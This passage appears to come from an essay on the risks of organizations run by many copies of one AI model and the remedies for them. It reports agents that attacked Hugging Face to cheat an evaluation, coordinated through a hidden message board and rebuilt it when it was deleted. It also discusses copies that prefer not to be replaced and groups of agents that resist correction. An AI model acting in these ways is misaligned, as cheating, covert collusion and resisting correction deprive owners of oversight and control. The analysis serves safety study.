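where 0.20 is what the owners want, *b* is an error that all the copies share, and *d* is the copy's own deviation. Suppose *b* is 0.13 and a batch has a risk of 0.25. If the deviations range from −0.02 to 0.02, every copy ships the batch. If they range from −0.15 to 0.15, some copies want to hold it, and the owners have a chance of hearing about it.

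A group can offer little protection when its members have the same tendencies. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the agents had set up a hidden message board using filenames in an internal package manager, a system that distributes software. They called themselves a "swarm", shared methods of attack, and in at least one case reasoned that they should continue because "peers" were doing it. OpenAI deleted the board without realizing what it was, and the agents built another. The foundation found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

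This is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents most likely to object may never have seen it. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with weakened refusals. Import AI (2026) warns that agents with their own communication channels can more easily develop misaligned goals together. *Safety's second way* argues that many safety researchers wrongly treated the attack as a warning about single agents. The attack could have come from a flaw already in each agent, one that grew as they talked, or both. Giving separate agents the same task with and without the board would help show which mattered more.

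Different aims don't guarantee that any copy will tell the humans. The sales copy and the safety copy may disagree about every batch and still both prefer that the owners not replace them. The post's author also notes that ideal agents with different aims could negotiate a joint plan and then act like a single agent. Different aims protect the owners only if at least one copy prefers the owners' control to any deal the other copies can offer.

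Deliberately creating differences may also have drawbacks. In the simulated consultancies that Shen and colleagues tested, the best combinations of business and ethics scores often came from organizations in which all or none of the copies were prompted to ignore ethics. A company under competitive pressure might therefore remove internal opposition just because it slows the work.

Copies that share values can also block correction when they have different information. Suppose the safety copy finds the overheating problem and warns the sales copy. The sales copy knows the engineering copy has the same weights and cares just as much about injuries, so it assumes engineering would have stopped the change if it were dangerous. Engineering makes the same assumption about sales. Their trust in each other's values is justified, but it leads each to overestimate what the other has checked. The Cooperative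 AI Foundation also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that individually accept human correction can resist it as a group.

A suspicious colleague might have checked. Differences in values therefore give an organization some protection, even when its only problem is that copies have separate information. But suspicion also makes copies share less, which makes that problem worse. A company can get most of the benefit by making someone responsible for checking, whatever the checker's values are.

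### Matching remedies to causes

Sharing information is the obvious remedy, but its effect depends on why the organization is drifting.

| Cause of drift | What sharing information does | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| All copies share a flaw | May remove the disagreement that would have alerted someone | Human checks, a monitor from another model family, outcomes measured independently |
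| No copy sees the whole | Corrects much of the problem | Passing every constraint down with the task, a copy that adds up all the desks' changes |
| Copies want different things | Leaves their different thresholds in place | A trade-off set by the owners, budgets and veto powers that no desk controls |
| Separate information has become separate aims | Helps early, but much less later | New copies that start from the original files instead of inherited notes |

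The risk in the first row can arise at the factory. Suppose both copies have the flawed threshold of 0.33. The sales copy estimates a risk of 0.10 from its file, and the safety copy estimates 0.40 from its own. The sales copy wants to ship and the safety copy wants to hold, so they ask the owners, who can read both files. If the copies instead share their files first, both estimate the risk at 0.23 and agree to ship without asking the owners, who would have held the batch. Sharing the files makes the copies' estimates more accurate, but it also makes the copies more effective at pursuing the wrong priority.

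The company can avoid this by having forks of the copies share their files while the original copies keep their separate views. It would then send the owners both the forks' pooled estimate and the original copies' disagreement. This takes extra computing power and some of the owners' time, so it makes sense mainly for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

Testing a model against itself can also reveal some shared flaws. In *AI 2027*, a supervisor asks Agent-3 to judge the same plan twice, erasing its memory in between. The supervisor attributes the plan first to OpenBrain and then to a competitor, and checks whether the verdict changes. This can catch favoritism, but not a priority that stays the same however someone asks the question, such as caring too little about burns. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends monitors built on different models, ideally from different families, because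 whatever misleads one copy may mislead them all. Even different families may share mistakes learned from similar data.

If copies want different things, the owners should state how many late orders they would accept to prevent one burn, and then check the decisions against that rate. This will settle the dispute if the copies are willing to follow the rate. If they aren't, the safety desk needs the power to hold a batch, and the sales desk must not control the safety desk's budget. Giving the sales copy more files without changing who decides could just help it find better arguments for shipping.

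Some causes are beyond any one company's control. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure and designing ways for companies to deal with one another more cooperatively, as well as giving AI systems better preferences. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. From this tracking, owners could see how dependent they had become on the copies, even if they couldn't yet tell what was wrong with the copies.
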